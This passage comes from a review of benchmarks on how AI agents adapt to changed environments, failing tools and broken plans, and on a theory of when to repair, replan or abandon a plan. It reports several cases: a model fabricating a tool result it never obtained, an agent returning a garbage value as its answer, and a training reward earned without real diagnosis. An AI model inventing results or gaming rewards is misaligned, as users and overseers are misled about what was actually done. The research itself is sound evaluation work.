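| Kimi-2.6 | 72.7 | 74.7 | 70.8 | 17.4 | 18.0 | 21.0 |

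GPT-5.4-mini improved with more reasoning, gaining 20.4 points on the changed tasks and 9.1 on the originals between low and high effort. GPT-OSS-120B gained 13.1 points on the changed tasks but almost as much on the originals, so the gap between its two scores hardly narrowed. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, and Singh and colleagues suggest that it may overthink at high effort. The limit of 8,192 tokens per response may also have cut off some of its longer reasoning.

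Engländer and colleagues also found that higher reasoning effort helped GPT-OSS-120B, which used the planted solution in 11 percent of Terminal-Bench runs at low effort and 37 percent at high effort. Neither study put the agents under time pressure, which can make longer reasoning a disadvantage, as in Gaia2.

### Training on changed tasks

If agents adapt badly because their training environments always behave as expected, training them in altered environments should help. Singh and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They used reinforcement learning, mainly GRPO, on three sets of 8,000 tasks:

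- The ordinary set contains 8,000 unchanged tasks.
- The unpaired set contains 4,000 unchanged tasks and changed versions of 4,000 others.
- The paired set contains 4,000 tasks in both versions.

They also trained the model on the ordinary set with ECHO, which adds training to predict what the terminal will display. The table gives scores on ET-eval, which shares no tasks with the training data. The last column is the changed score as a percentage of the original score.

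| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original | Changed | Gap | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 7.1 | 29.2 | 20 |
| GRPO, ordinary tasks | 56.9 | 11.1 | 45.8 | 20 |
| ECHO, ordinary tasks | 68.7 | 26.3 | 42.4 | 38 |
| GRPO, unpaired | 56.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 49 |
| GRPO, paired | 59.8 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 49 |
| GRPO, paired, with labelled actions | 64.3 | 37.9 | 26.4 | 59 |

Ordinary training with GRPO raised both scores but widened the gap between them. The model still kept only a fifth of its successes when the environment changed, the same share as before training, so it got better at the tasks but not at adapting. ECHO, which trains the model to predict the terminal's output, also widened the gap, but it nearly doubled the share of successes kept. By that measure, it did help the model adapt.

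Training on changed tasks more than doubled the score on changed tasks compared with ordinary GRPO and cut the gap from 45.8 to about 30 points. The number of training tasks was the same in each case, so the improvement comes from the kind of task. It made little difference whether training included both versions of a task or changed versions of other tasks.

For the last row of the table, the model had to label each command with its purpose: execute, inspect, diagnose, revise or verify. Adding these instructions to the model trained on paired tasks raised its changed score from 29.5 to 32.6 percent, and a new model trained with them scored 37.9 percent. This supports the idea that agents adapt better when they consider the purpose of each step.

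Rewarding the model for particular steps was much less effective. One scheme gave it extra credit for trying new fixes once a command had failed and it had labelled a step "diagnose" or "revise". Such steps followed failures more often, up from 31.5 to 88.2 percent, but the share of commands that failed also rose, from 17.0 to 41.2 percent, and the changed score fell to 25.1 percent. The reward depended on labels and command patterns, so the model could earn it without a correct diagnosis. Two other schemes raised the changed score by less than one point.

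It is unclear how far these gains carry over to other tasks. GPT-5.5 built the changed training tasks and the changed test tasks by the same method, so the trained model may have learned what AGNI's changes tend to look like. On TB-Lite, which comes from a different source, the score on changed tasks rose only from 2.7 percent with ordinary GRPO to 5.0 percent with paired tasks. The TB-Lite tasks are very hard for such a small model.

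Engländer and colleagues tried three times to train agents to notice unexpected information, without success. One attempt involved removing files during a run and putting them back. They trained their models to imitate selected runs, whereas Singh and colleagues let theirs learn by trial and error. This may explain the different results, but the two studies also measured different behaviour.

### When the change comes during the run

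Each AGNI task contains only one change, which is already in place when the agent types its first command, so the agent never has to deal with work it completed under the old conditions. The adaptation gap measures how well agents cope when an environment isn't what they expected, but it may not predict how they would respond if a folder became read-only halfway through the job.

*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests fifteen open-weight models on 24 tasks, such as booking a trip or matching invoices to orders, each in two versions. In one version, the agent has the correct information from the start. In the other, it starts with outdated information, and a notice with the correction appears when it first uses that information. Both versions have the same goal and grader.

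The models completed 129 of 360 tasks when they had the correct information from the start and 97 when the correction came later, a gap of 8.9 points. In 52 cases a model solved only the version with correct information from the start, and in 20 it solved only the version with the later correction. Each model tried each version only once, so some of these differences are probably chance. A model with a 50% chance of solving each version would get different results on half of its pairs. Chance affects AGNI's gaps less because it uses five attempts per task.

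The correction is also easier to handle than AGNI's changes, because the notice states what is different and, in most tasks, arrives before the agent has done anything it would need to undo. The exceptions are three software tasks, where the agent has already written some code. In those tasks, seven results changed from failure to success and one from success to failure. These changes are too few to show that late corrections help, but there is no sign that late corrections did more harm than early ones.

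Zhu and colleagues also used pairs to test whether agents check their work. In twelve of the tasks, an action such as issuing a refund first returns an unclear status like "pending". The action has gone through in only one version of each pair. The agent sees the same message in both, so it has to look up the refund to find out whether it went through. The models succeeded in 67 of 180 runs when the action had gone through, 14 of 180 when it hadn't, and 70 of 180 when the status was clear.

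The unclear status appeared in 310 runs, and in 235 of them the agent never found out which version it was in, because it neither looked up the result nor successfully repeated the action. If Zhu and colleagues had tested only the version in which the action went through, the unclear status would have seemed to make almost no difference.

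## Can agents find another route when tools break or new constraints appear?

When a tool fails, an agent can retry it, look for another way to reach the goal, or stop and tell the user the task can't be done. The right choice depends on whether the fault is temporary and whether another route exists. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 block an agent's route to see what it does next.

### When to retry and when to reroute

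*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts tool faults in two ways. A fault is explicit if the tool returns an error message, and implicit if it returns a wrong result in the normal format. It is transient if it affects only the first call, and permanent if it affects every call. The paper's benchmark, ToolMaze, tests agents on all four combinations.

In one of its sample requests, a user wants Apple's share price in euros. Suppose the agent has to look up the price in dollars, convert it and email the result, and has two tools that can look up share prices. If the first lookup tool fails, the right response depends on how it fails.

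| Kind of fault | First call returns | Second call returns | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, transient | "Service temporarily unavailable" | The correct price | Retry |
| Explicit, permanent | "Tool permanently removed" | The same error | Use the other price tool |
| Implicit, transient | A price of −$50 | The correct price | Retry |
| Implicit, permanent | A price of −$50 | −$50 again | Use the other price tool |

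The agent can tell from the wording of the two error messages whether a retry is worthwhile. With the negative price, the agent has to notice that something is wrong, and it can only find out whether the fault is permanent by calling the tool again. If there were no other price tool, a permanent fault would make the task impossible, and the agent should say so without sending the email.

An agent can handle all these cases by retrying once, then switching tools, and stopping if there is no other tool to try. It has to notice the fault but doesn't need to understand it. ToolMaze's explicit faults are therefore an easier test than the ambiguous "booking failed" message, which could mean a mistyped flight number or a withdrawn route.

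The rule is also less safe outside the benchmark. Retrying a price lookup is harmless, but a payment tool might time out after charging the user, and a retry could charge them twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that a tool's response can be missing, delayed or inconsistent with what happened. As with the unclear refunds in AGIBenchmark, the agent should check whether the first call worked before trying again.

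### Replacing one tool or a whole chain

ToolMaze has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. Each task is a directed acyclic graph, a diagram without loops in which arrows run from each tool call to the later calls that use its result. Zhu, Ma and colleagues build the graph before having a language model write the user's request, so they can list every sequence of calls that completes the task.

The tasks come in four levels, with 100 tasks in each:

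- C1 tasks are a single chain of calls with no alternatives.
- C2 tasks have a step that the agent can complete with a different tool or, in some cases, with several tools instead of one.
- C3 tasks have a step that takes several tools, and a different set of tools can replace them.
- C4 tasks are longer and have at least two steps with alternatives.

Every task runs once without a fault and once with each kind of fault. If several tools can do the same step, the fault hits whichever one the agent tries first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck. The other tools keep working.

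C2 and C3 tasks both have two valid routes on average, and without faults the agents do about equally well on them. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 74 percent of each, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 81 percent of the C2 tasks and 79 percent of the C3 tasks. With an explicit, permanent fault, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 68 percent of the C2 tasks but only 38 percent of the C3 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 55 and 23 percent. These agents could often substitute one tool for another, but they were much worse at replacing a chain of tools, which is closer to building a new plan.

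The next table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed, averaged over the four levels, for five of the nine models tested. In each fault column, the first figure is for standard instructions and the second is for instructions that warn about faults.

| Model | No fault | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Implicit, transient | Implicit, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 / 75.5 | 27.0 / 39.5 | 5.8 / 27.8 | 6.0 / 25.3 |
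| GLM-5.1 | 75.8 | 60.0 / 66.3 | 32.5 / 37.0 | 8.0 / 14.8 | 8.5 / 17.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 / 65.3 | 30.0 / 42.5 | 6.8 / 43.3 | 9.0 / 34.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.8 | 68.0 / 71.3 | 34.8 / 46.8 | 12.0 / 25.5 | 9.8 / 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0 | 42.3 / 48.8 | 18.8 / 24.0 | 3.3 / 9.5 | 2.3 / 6.0 |

Explicit, transient faults cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 77 to 49 percent, even though a single retry fixes each one. When its instructions warned of failures, it scored 75.5 percent, so it was able to retry but often didn't without the warning.

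Besides making agents alert, the warning instructs them to stop and report any step that no tool can complete, while the standard instructions only require them to complete everything. On C1 tasks with an explicit, permanent fault, where stopping is the right answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 9 to 60 percent with the warning. Some of that gain probably comes from being allowed to stop.

Among the six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points on tasks without faults, but only 4.9 points in the recovery rate. Six models from several developers are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is consistent with AGNI's finding that ordinary scores can be a poor guide to adaptation.

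### Wrong results without an error message

In ToolMaze, agents recovered least often from implicit faults, which produce no error message. They recovered from 81.4 percent of the explicit, transient faults they encountered, but the rate was 53.8 percentage points lower for implicit, transient faults. For permanent faults, the rate was 38.1 percent when the fault was explicit and 20.5 points lower when it was implicit. The abstract gives the average drop as "around 37%", meaning percentage points; relative to the recovery rate for explicit faults, the drop is about 62 percent.

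Zhu, Ma and colleagues told the model that wrote these wrong results to make each one detectable by common sense alone. Examples include Tokyo's weather in answer to a question about Beijing, and a confirmed booking without a booking number.

Agents also accept wrong results that are more plausible. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with web search, a code executor and a second language model as tools, and altered what the tools returned. On average, agents adopted the altered result more than a third of the time for every tool, and 68.0 percent of the time for web search. They often did so on questions they answered correctly without tools. In some runs, the agent questioned the result or even stated the correct answer in its reasoning. Prompting agents to verify results reduced this overreliance for all three tools and had little effect on accuracy when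 the tools were right.

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how a wrong result spreads through a longer task. It gives agents 327 tasks set in a retail company. In one task, the agent starts with the ID of a delivery attempt and has to find the account that paid for the purchase. One route takes eight tool calls and leads through the shipment, the order, a return request and a refund. The agent can't see a list of tools, so it has to search for them by describing the information it has, the information it wants, or both.

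The benchmark has 1,665 tools, but only 185 of them are useful. Each useful tool has five decoys, described as unavailable or unreliable, and three replacements. If the benchmark blocks a useful tool, an agent that searches for it finds the replacements instead. One replacement returns an error, another returns a wrong value without an error, and the third does something related but different.

When Liu, Lin and colleagues blocked the same tools but used only one kind of replacement at a time, every model they compared scored lowest with the wrong values. With all three kinds present, agents passed a wrong value on to another tool in 42.2 percent of cases, but never an error message. They usually rejected the tools with a different purpose, which made up at most 3 percent of the replacements they called.

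In one run, GPT-5.4 had almost finished when a tool for finding an account number returned an error. It tried a similar tool, which returned "aaabbbundefined", and gave that as its final answer. The word "undefined" should have made it suspicious, even though the correct answer, "acct_tok_4242", was also an unfamiliar code. Switching tools after the error was the right response in a test of recovery, but the agent failed because it didn't check the new result.

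### GPT-5.4's fall from 52 to 11 percent

According to the abstract of *PlanBench-XL*, GPT-5.4's accuracy "collapses" from 51.90 percent without blocking to 11.36 percent under the most severe blocking. The body of the paper supports the size of this fall. Accuracy dropped to around 30 percent when blocking left only one route, and to slightly above 10 percent when that route was the longest one. Neither percentage in the abstract corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 327, so Liu, Lin and colleagues probably excluded some runs.

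The first drop, of about 22 points, better measures how blocking affects the agent, because the second, of nearly 20 points, also reflects the extra steps in the longest route. Agents did worse on tasks with longer solutions even when nothing was blocked, since each step is another chance to make a mistake. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing performance on the longest remaining routes with performance on unblocked tasks that need the same number of calls.

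PlanBench-XL also blocks tools before the agent starts, so the agent never uses a working version of a blocked tool and doesn't have to abandon a method that worked earlier in the run. In this respect, the benchmark is closer to the altered environments used to measure the adaptation gap than to STT-Arena's sudden disruptions.

### Constraints that appear only when a plan breaks them

What the user wants can also rule out a route. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents plan 307 household tasks, such as removing the wrinkles from a suit. Each task has hidden constraints, and the agent learns of one only by proposing a plan that violates it.

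The agent might propose ironing the suit and learn that the house has no iron. It might then suggest a clothes steamer, and the user says they are worried about tools that produce a lot of heat. The agent now needs a method without an iron or high heat, perhaps hanging the suit up slightly damp. A medium-difficulty task has on average about 20 constraints on the available tools and 22 on the user's preferences, but the agent discovers only those it runs into.

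A run ends when a plan satisfies every constraint, when the agent runs out of turns, or when it goes two turns in a row without finding a new constraint, which usually means it is repeating known violations. Language-model judges also score whether the tools would be available in a household and whether the plan is physically plausible, would achieve the goal and is safe. A plan succeeds only if it meets every constraint and scores at least 4 out of 5 on each of these four points.

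| Model | Met every constraint (%) | Also passed the quality check (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.6 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85.3 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.2 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.0 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.2 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.4 | 14.4 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at finding a plan that nobody objected to, but nearly two thirds of its plans didn't pass. Most models were weakest at proposing plans that would achieve the goal. For example, an agent asked to get the wrinkles out of a suit can satisfy a growing list of prohibitions by suggesting gentler and gentler methods, until it suggests one too gentle to remove the wrinkles.

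Liu, Qian and colleagues also found that quality scores fell from turn to turn as constraints accumulated. That trend is hard to interpret because the later turns include only the tasks that the agent hadn't yet solved, which are probably harder. Comparing the same tasks with different numbers of hidden constraints gives better evidence, and accuracy also fell in that comparison as constraints were added.

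When tasks had only one type of constraint, models did worse with preferences than with missing tools, possibly because a single preference can rule out several tools. An objection to heat, for example, rules out irons, steamers and hairdryers.

AdaPlanBench leaves out much of what makes recovery difficult elsewhere. Its feedback specifies the violated constraint, so the agent doesn't have to work out what went wrong. The agent also never carries out its plan, so it has no half-finished work to undo.

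### When the reliable tool changes during a session

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tests whether an agent notices when a tool it has come to rely on stops working. The design comes from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person learns a rule for sorting cards and the examiner then changes the rule without warning.

The agent handles scheduling requests over 90 turns. It has three groups of calendar tools that do the same job, but only one group is reliable at a time. The reliable group can change after turns 15, 40 and 65. The tool descriptions stay the same, so the agent can learn of a change only from which calls succeed or fail.

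Ye runs the session to turn 40, then continues it in three versions. In one, the previously reliable group becomes reliable again. In another, a group that has never worked becomes the reliable one. In the third, nothing changes. Because all three share the same history, differences between them show the effect of the change.

The table covers the version in which a group that had never worked became reliable. All figures are percentages, averaged over 16 runs.

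| Model | Turns completed | Calls to the reliable group | Turns without any call to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87 | 25 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66 | 40 | 34 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60 | 17 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 39 | 23 | 57 |

GPT-5.5 completed the most turns, but only a quarter of its calls went to the reliable group. In about half of the turns, it called all three groups. This usually succeeds because a turn counts as completed if at least one call goes to the reliable group and the agent does the rest of the job properly. Even when nothing had changed, only 52 percent of GPT-5.5's calls went to the reliable group, so it wasn't hedging only in response to the change.

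Hedging makes sense for looking up free times in a calendar, because extra lookups use few resources and do no harm. But an agent that hedged when booking flights could buy three tickets instead of one.

The other models were more likely to settle into a routine. DeepSeek V4 Pro tended to commit early to one group of tools. If that group later proved reliable, it did very well; otherwise, it often kept using the failing tools. An average over its runs does not show these two extremes.

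### Do more attempts help?

An agent only needs to try a second time when a fault is temporary, as with most of the random failures in Gaia2's Noise split. More attempts helped much less when a route was blocked. In PlanBench-XL, Liu, Lin and colleagues told an agent to keep exploring whenever it was about to finish with a wrong answer, up to five times per task. Most models gained less than five percentage points and still scored far lower than they did without blocking.

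In the failed PlanBench-XL runs with blocking, agents had already seen a tool that would have brought them closer to the goal before 71.1 percent of their unhelpful calls. They tended to use tools from recent searches, but many of the useful ones had appeared earlier. Searching longer doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse by pushing useful tools further back in the record of the run.

More detailed feedback had mixed effects in AdaPlanBench. When Liu, Qian and colleagues repeated all known constraints at every turn, the share of plans that met every constraint typically rose by 5 to 15 points. Overall accuracy rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models tested, so forgetting was a minor cause of failure. When they told agents what was wrong with a plan's quality and let them revise it up to six times, accuracy rose by about 10 points, but the share of plans that met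 every constraint fell by about 20 points for two closed models and 40 for two open ones. The agents often addressed the newest complaint by breaking an earlier constraint.

A short rule for handling failures can work better than extra attempts. Ye told agents to reuse the tool that had succeeded most recently and to switch tool groups after a failure. Ye scored agents by multiplying the shares of calls that went to the reliable group after each change, so an agent that sent half its calls there in each of two periods would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The instruction raised GPT-5.5's average score from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. MiMo V2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite hardly improved, so the rule helps only models that can follow it consistently.

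### Is there always another route?

Most of these benchmarks guarantee a solution. PlanBench-XL always leaves at least one route open, and AdaPlanBench uses a known solution to each household task when checking its constraints. *Hell or High Water*, by Wang and colleagues, makes functions unavailable while an agent searches among more than 4,000 of them, but keeps every task solvable. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) introduces ToolBench-X, a benchmark of unreliable tools in which every task is also solvable.

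PlanBench-XL guarantees that every task is solvable, which makes scoring simpler because giving up is always wrong. GPT-5.4 still gave up often, even though its instructions included this guarantee. Excluding formatting errors, 77.3 percent of its failed runs without blocking and 80.6 percent of those with blocking ended with it saying that it couldn't find the answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash more often gave a wrong value, and Gemini 3.5 Flash usually kept searching until it ran out of turns. All three kinds of failure score zero, although a user would probably rather be told that the agent couldn't find an account number than be given an invented one.

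Some ToolMaze tasks have no way around a permanent fault, so an agent has to judge whether to continue. With the warning about faults, GPT-5.5 recovered from 86 percent of explicit, permanent faults on C1 tasks, where the right response is to stop. On C3 tasks, where another chain of tools still works, it recovered from only 5 percent with the warning, compared with 11 percent without it. The warning made the model better at stopping but did not help it find another route, and may have made it stop too soon.

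The right answer isn't always clear in ToolMaze either. An agent should switch to another route whenever one exists, according to the benchmark's stated rules. But in a published example of a C2 task with an implicit, permanent fault, the agent completes the steps it can and then halts, and the run is labelled successful. Either that task had no usable alternative or the grading accepted an unnecessary stop.

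Another tool may be available without being an acceptable substitute. Liu, Zhang and colleagues test whether agents know when not to act. In one task, the agent has to check that disaster supplies are available before requesting them, but the checking tool is missing. One model made up the result without calling any tool. Claude Opus 4.7 told the user that the tool was missing and offered three options. A benchmark that rewards any route to the final state could favour an agent that skips the check.

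### Deliberate replanning or trial and error

An agent can reach the goal by working out which route is still open or by trying tools until one works. A success rate can't distinguish the two. ToolMaze comes closer by measuring how many calls a recovery takes. If *c* is the number of calls the agent makes after first encountering a fault and *c*\* is the smallest number that would have been enough, the cost of a successful recovery is

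1 − *c*\* / max(*c*, *c*\*).

If a task can be done in four calls, an agent that takes five gets a penalty of 0.2, and one that takes ten gets a penalty of 0.6. A failed run gets a penalty of 1.

The published average costs can make an agent look efficient when it fails early, because runs in which it never reached the fault count as zero. Qwen3.5-35B completed only 11 percent of C2 tasks with an implicit, permanent fault, so its average cost should be at least 0.89. The published figure is 0.45 because many of its runs failed before reaching the fault.

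Making few calls doesn't prove that an agent reasoned well, either. C2 and C3 tasks have two routes on average, so once one fails there is usually only one left. The number of calls is more informative on C4 tasks, which have six routes on average, because an agent that guesses has more chances to go wrong.

PlanBench-XL checks whether each tool call produces information needed on any valid route, so an agent gets credit for useful work even if it doesn't take the expected path. The check also shows where a failed run went wrong. When no tools were blocked, 72.4 percent of GPT-5.4's failed runs made some progress, then left every valid route and never made progress again. Across four models, only 3.0 percent of failed runs returned to a useful route after leaving it. Agents therefore had more trouble returning to a useful route than finding one at first.

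*CostBench* (2025) assigns each tool a random price, offers several routes to the same result, and blocks some options during the task. An agent can find a working route and still pay too much, so it has to compare the remaining routes again after each change. Because the prices are random, it can't rely on what such tools usually cost.

Ye's test most clearly separates learning which tools work from trying them all, at least in the simple case of switching between equivalent tools. An agent that has learned which group works should send most of its calls there, while one that tries everything spreads them out. The version of the test without a change shows how much the agent spreads its calls anyway. By this measure, GPT-5.5's 87 percent completion rate came largely from trying several tools in each turn. But when Ye told it to stay with what worked and switch after a failure, it sent most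 of its calls to the right group, so it could adapt in a more targeted way than it did by default.

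## When is it right to keep, repair or abandon a plan?

An agent can change its plan too often as well as too rarely. If the airline moves the Oslo flight to another gate, the booking is still valid, and an agent that cancels it and starts a new search wastes time and perhaps money. A benchmark that rewards replanning therefore needs a standard for when replanning is correct. Around 1990, researchers began testing when agents should replan, using ordinary programs rather than language models as the agents.

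### Bold and cautious agents

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presents a simulated grid on which an agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes. Tiles, holes and obstacles appear and disappear at rates the experimenter chooses while the agent works. A hole may vanish while the agent is pushing a tile towards it, or a better one may open nearby.

They used the grid to evaluate a strategy from Pollack's earlier work. Under this strategy, an agent with a plan ignores conflicting options unless one looks promising enough to consider. This saves thinking time, but the agent misses some opportunities.

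*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare "bold" agents, which finish a plan before reconsidering it, with "cautious" agents, which reconsider after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time confirming plans that were still good. Cautious agents tended to do better when the world changed quickly, because they noticed sooner that a hole had disappeared. Caution was less useful when planning took longer.

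No single strategy was best across these conditions. A benchmark in which every task contains a change that breaks the agent's plan resembles the fast-changing environments in Kinny and Georgeff's experiments, so it will tend to favour cautious agents.

### Why a new plan should resemble the old one

Changing a plan can also inconvenience other people. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) compared repairing a failed plan, by adapting it, with replanning from scratch. They used "stability" to mean how much of the old plan survives, and argued that it is valuable in itself. Their repair method preserved more of the plan than replanning did and found new plans more efficiently. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) cites figures from their paper for one set of transport problems, in which repair changed 8.9 percent of the original plan's first-step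 actions and replanning changed 66.0 percent.

Repairing a plan isn't always faster than replanning. As Tewari notes, Nebel and Koehler had already proved that adapting a plan is, in the worst case, no more efficient than making a new one.

Cushing and Kambhampati, whose 2005 argument Tewari builds on, questioned whether a new plan should aim to resemble the old one. In their view, people want a plan to stay the same mainly because others have relied on it. Suppose a user is flying to Oslo for a conference and the organizers cancel it. A repair that changes the plan as little as possible still sends the user to Oslo, which makes sense only if the user has, say, promised to meet a friend there. Cushing and Kambhampati therefore proposed adding each promise to the planning problem as a goal with its own value, and then planning from scratch.

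### Three options and a threshold

Tewari combines these ideas in a mathematical theory of when to repair a plan, replan from scratch or abandon the goal, which can mean handing the task to a person.

Whether to keep, repair or abandon a plan depends on how much of the remaining plan is damaged. When an action becomes impossible, the agent must recheck every later action that relied on it. If a plan has *n* actions left and the damage affects *k* of them, including the impossible ones, the depth of the damage is *d* = *k*/*n*.

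Take a trip with three steps, each dependent on the one before: a flight to Copenhagen, a flight from there to Oslo, and a bus into the city. Losing the first flight affects all three steps, losing the second affects two, and losing the bus affects one, so a single failure affects two steps on average. In general, the average is

*α* = 1 + *R*/*n*,

where *R* is the number of pairs of actions in which one depends on the other, directly or through a chain. Here *R* is 3 and *n* is 3. For a single chain of 30 actions, *α* is 15.5. If the same 30 actions form three separate chains of ten, it is only 5.5.

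This count can overstate the damage. If another flight reaches Copenhagen at the same time as the lost one, the rest of the trip is unaffected.

Tewari then gives each option a value:

- Repair: *V* − Δ(*d*) − *c*_R(*d*) − *σδ*_R(*d*)*n*
- Replan: *V* − *c*_P − *σδ*_P*n*
- Abandon: *W*

*V* is the value of the best plan still available, and Δ(*d*) is how much worse the repaired plan is. *c*_R(*d*) and *c*_P are the value lost to computing and delay when repairing and replanning, respectively. The two *δ* terms measure how much each option changes the plan, per action, and *σ* is the loss that each unit of change causes for people or agents who rely on the old plan. *W* is the value of the best alternative to continuing.

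The theory assumes that deeper damage takes more effort to repair, lowers the quality of the repaired plan and forces more changes. It also assumes that repair never changes more of the plan than replanning does, and that repairing a destroyed plan is no better than starting again, apart from the penalty for changes. The basic version also assumes that the agent knows how deep the damage is and that a new plan always works.

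Under these assumptions, the value of repair falls steadily as the damage deepens, while the values of replanning and abandoning the goal stay the same. The agent should therefore repair the plan if the damage is below a certain depth, and otherwise replan or abandon the goal, whichever has the higher value. If the penalty for change is large enough, repair is better than replanning at every depth.

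### An example with 30 actions

In Tewari's illustrative settings, the plan has 30 remaining actions and a value of 40. Replanning costs 3 and has a *δ*_P of 0.8. Repair costs 6*d*^1.2, reduces quality by 8*d*^1.5, and has a *δ*_R of 0.25*d*. The table gives the resulting values with no price on change and with a price of 0.25.

| Actions affected | Repair, *σ* = 0 | Replan, *σ* = 0 | Repair, *σ* = 0.25 | Replan, *σ* = 0.25 |
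|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 30 | 38.4 | 37.0 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 15 of 30 | 34.6 | 37.0 | 33.6 | 31.0 |
| 24 of 30 | 29.7 | 37.0 | 28.2 | 31.0 |

With 6 actions affected, the agent should repair the plan whether or not others rely on it, and with 24 it should replan either way. With 15, it should replan if nobody else relies on the plan and repair if others do. The threshold for replanning is a depth of about 0.32 without a penalty for changing the plan and about 0.65 with one.

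The option to abandon the goal affects the agent's choice only if the alternative is good. Suppose handing the trip to a human travel agent is worth 32. With the penalty for changing the plan, replanning is worth only 31, so the agent should never replan. It should repair up to a depth of about 0.59 and hand over the trip beyond that.

The example also shows when the agent should check how bad the damage is. Suppose the penalty for change is 0.25, the agent cannot hand over, and the damage is equally likely to affect 6 or 24 actions. Without checking, the agent's best choice is to repair, which gives an average value of 33.1. If it checks first, it can repair in the mild case and replan in the severe one, which raises the average to 34.5. The check is therefore worthwhile if making it reduces the value by less than about 1.4. If the agent already knows that the damage is severe, checking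 its exact depth doesn't help, because the agent will replan anyway.

An agent can also keep a damaged plan that still works. In a second version of the theory, small mismatches between plan and environment build up over time, and every revision carries a penalty. The best policy is then to tolerate the mismatch until it is large enough to justify a revision, even though the agent would no longer choose that plan if it started fresh. Tewari also assumes that each repair makes the plan more awkward to carry out, so after enough repairs, rebuilding the plan can be better than repairing it again.

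In 22 of the 25 sets of values Tewari tried, more frequent disruptions made it best to wait longer before revising a plan, because a repaired plan soon needed repair again. Kinny and Georgeff's results favour more frequent reconsideration in a fast-changing world. The two findings are compatible because an agent can check its plan often and still change it only when the mismatch between the plan and current conditions is large.

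### When replanning is free

Language models are reducing the effort needed to make a new plan. In the example, if that effort falls from 3 to 0.3 and there is no penalty for change, the threshold for starting afresh drops from 0.32 to about 0.06. The agent should then start afresh whenever the damage reaches two of the plan's 30 actions. As the effort approaches zero, so does the threshold, and the agent should replan at every disturbance.

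With a penalty of 0.25 for change, however, the threshold stays at about 0.48 even when replanning takes no effort. Tewari concludes that when making a new plan takes no effort, an agent should keep its old one only for the sake of the people or agents relying on it.

This conclusion depends on replanning always producing the best available plan. A language model may introduce a mistake into a new plan, such as changing a date that was correct in the old one, which is another reason to keep the parts that work. Tewari extends the theory to replanning that sometimes fails, which has the same effect as a higher replanning cost. Replanning is "free" only if it also takes no time, because *c*_P covers delay as well as computing.

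Tewari didn't test the theory on language models. Numerical checks on thousands of randomly generated cases found no violations of the theorems. These checks support the algebra but can't show whether real agents' costs follow the assumed pattern. For evidence from planning systems, Tewari relies on Fox and colleagues' experiments and a recent travel-planning benchmark.

### Three ways to revise a trip

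That benchmark comes from Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* Each case contains a traveller's request, the itinerary they accepted, and a flight, hotel or attraction that has become unavailable. The benchmark has 500 cases with one disruption, 125 of them unsolvable, and 200 solvable cases with two or three disruptions at once.

Yuan and colleagues compared three methods:

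- LLM-Z3 replans from scratch. A language model extracts the traveller's requirements, and a constraint solver, a program that searches for a combination satisfying fixed rules, builds an itinerary without trying to preserve the old one.
- IPyHOPPER, a repair method that uses no language model, treats the trip as a hierarchy of tasks. It replaces the smallest part that contains the failure and moves up to a larger part if that doesn't work. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) had earlier examined it alongside other repair methods of this kind.
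- The iTIMO adapter has a language model edit the itinerary directly by adding, replacing or deleting items.

In the table of results, the first and third methods use Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language model. The figures for edits and for the share of the itinerary kept cover only successful repairs.

| Method | One disruption: success | Edits | Kept | Several disruptions: success | Edits | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
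| LLM-Z3 | 97.0% | 6.6 | 65% | 93.0% | 9.1 | 57% |
| IPyHOPPER | 96.8% | 1.0 | 93% | 89.0% | 2.2 | 87% |
| iTIMO adapter | 87.8% | 1.0 | 93% | 67.0% | 2.1 | 86% |

With one disruption, the first two methods succeeded almost equally often, but replanning made more than six times as many changes. Success rates alone don't measure this difference, which matters to a traveller who has already told friends where to meet.

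Direct editing was the least successful of the three approaches here. It used about 23,500 tokens per case with one disruption, compared with about 1,400 for LLM-Z3, even though a successful repair changed only one item on average.

Tewari predicts that replanning becomes more attractive as the damage gets deeper, and cites LLM-Z3's lead over IPyHOPPER in cases with several disruptions. This is weak support because the lead is only eight cases out of 200, and it disappears when LLM-Z3 uses either of the other two language models Yuan and colleagues tested. IPyHOPPER also ran out of time in 12 of its 22 failures, so a limit longer than five minutes might have closed the gap.

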